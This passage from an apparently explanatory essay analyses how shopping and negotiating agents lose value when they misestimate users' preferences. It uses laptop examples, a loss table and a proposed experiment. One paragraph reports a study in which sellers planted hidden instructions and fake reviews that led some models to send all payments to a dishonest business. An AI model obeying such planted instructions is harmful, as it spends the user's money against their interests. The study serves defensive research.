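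When the agent knows the exact value of walking away, a bad purchase can leave the user at most e worse off than not buying, which is half the earlier bound. But a seller with many possible offers can look for the one that the agent overestimates most, so the average error matters very little.

This can happen even when the other party is cooperative. Many negotiating agents infer the other side's preferences from its offers to find deals that suit both. If the user's agent makes offers based on the wrong weights, a cooperative opponent will learn those weights and propose deals that score well on them. Both agents may then rate a deal highly even if it is a poor one for the user.

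A seller can also influence the agent directly. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and hidden instructions often directed all their payments to the dishonest business. In these cases, the seller corrupted the decision even though the agent had the right information about the user.

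Pessimism is more useful against a seller who exploits errors than it was in choosing between the two laptops. An agent that values each deal at its lowest compatible utility gives P alone 1/3, so it walks away and the user gets 0.55. If both laptops are on offer, the user loses only 0.05 compared with the better one, instead of 0.20. But if the true weights were (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), P alone would be worth 0.8, and walking away would lose 0.25.

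The agent can also keep the user's budget and its estimated weights private, although a patient seller may still learn something from the offers the agent accepts. The agent should check with the user when an offer scores unusually well but is unlike anything the user ranked, because the estimate is least reliable for such offers and the seller may have chosen the offer for that reason.

### Agreements that cannot be undone

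The user loses less from a wrong choice if it can be reversed. Suppose returning a laptop loses the user 0.05 in utility, and the other one can still be bought. With true weights of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the user returns P alone and loses 0.05 instead of 0.20. If all compatible weights are equally likely, being able to return the laptop reduces the average loss from buying P alone from 0.028 to 0.011. This assumes that the user notices the mistake and that the second offer is still open.

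A return also provides information, because a user who exchanges P alone for D and W together supplies the comparison that was missing from the ranking. A user bound by a contract may discover the same preference but can't act on it until the next purchase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, revising the objective, also helps only if the person can still change the result.

A wrong model also does more harm when the contract is long. A bad choice of lunch spoils one meal, while a badly chosen three-year energy contract repeats the same loss every month. The agent should therefore ask more questions before it signs a long or binding agreement, because the answers are worth more when the stakes are higher and take about the same effort to give. If the user can cancel freely, it may be reasonable to act on one fitted function and correct mistakes later.

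Neither of the two market experiments shows how much of the loss from a mistake a real customer could recover. Bansal and colleagues' agents could search, send messages, make proposals, pay and receive replies, but not ask for refunds. Their simulated customers never had to live with a purchase, so the results give only the size of each mistake.

### Which approach loses least

In the laptop example, we can calculate the loss for each of the main approaches. The first two numerical columns cover every set of weights that fits the user's ranking, and the last uses the true weights from the start of this section.

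| What the agent does | Average loss if all compatible weights are equally likely | Largest possible loss | Loss if the true weights are (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on one compatible function drawn at random | 0.083 | 1 | 0.15 on average |
| Minimises the maximum regret | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Maximises expected utility under a uniform prior | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Asks which laptop the user prefers and gets a correct answer | The cost of asking | The cost of asking | The cost of asking |

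Drawing one function at random is the worst approach on average, with three times the loss of the next two. But it does better than those two approaches for this user, because they always buy P alone and a random function sometimes favours D and W. The averages also depend on the mix of users. If most people had fairly balanced weights, as under the earlier prior with k = 4, always buying P would lose about 0.08 more on average than always buying D and W.

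Published results allow only partial comparisons of the approaches. Bourdache and colleagues' experiments, the tests of RIGA and the 2020 negotiation contest each covered some of them, but none tested them all with the same information and offers.

In a head-to-head test, real people would each rank perhaps ten contracts of a kind they need. Four agents would receive each person's ranking and face the same offers. One would fit a single utility function, another would minimise maximum regret, a third would use probabilities, and the fourth could ask questions. All four should use the same bargaining tactics and purchasing software, so that an agent's failure to follow its model isn't mistaken for a fault in the model.

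The researchers would need a measure of loss that doesn't rely on any of the fitted functions. They could show each person all the offers afterwards, without saying which one the agent chose, and ask which is best and how much money would make each of the others equally attractive. The loss is the amount given for the agent's choice, and the researchers should add the time the person spent answering questions. People may be unsure of these amounts, so the researchers should repeat some of the questions.

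The test should include some sellers with fixed offers and others who adapt to what the agent accepts. Some contracts should be binding and others easy to cancel. An approach that does well when offers are fixed and contracts are easy to cancel might do badly when the seller adapts and the user can't cancel.
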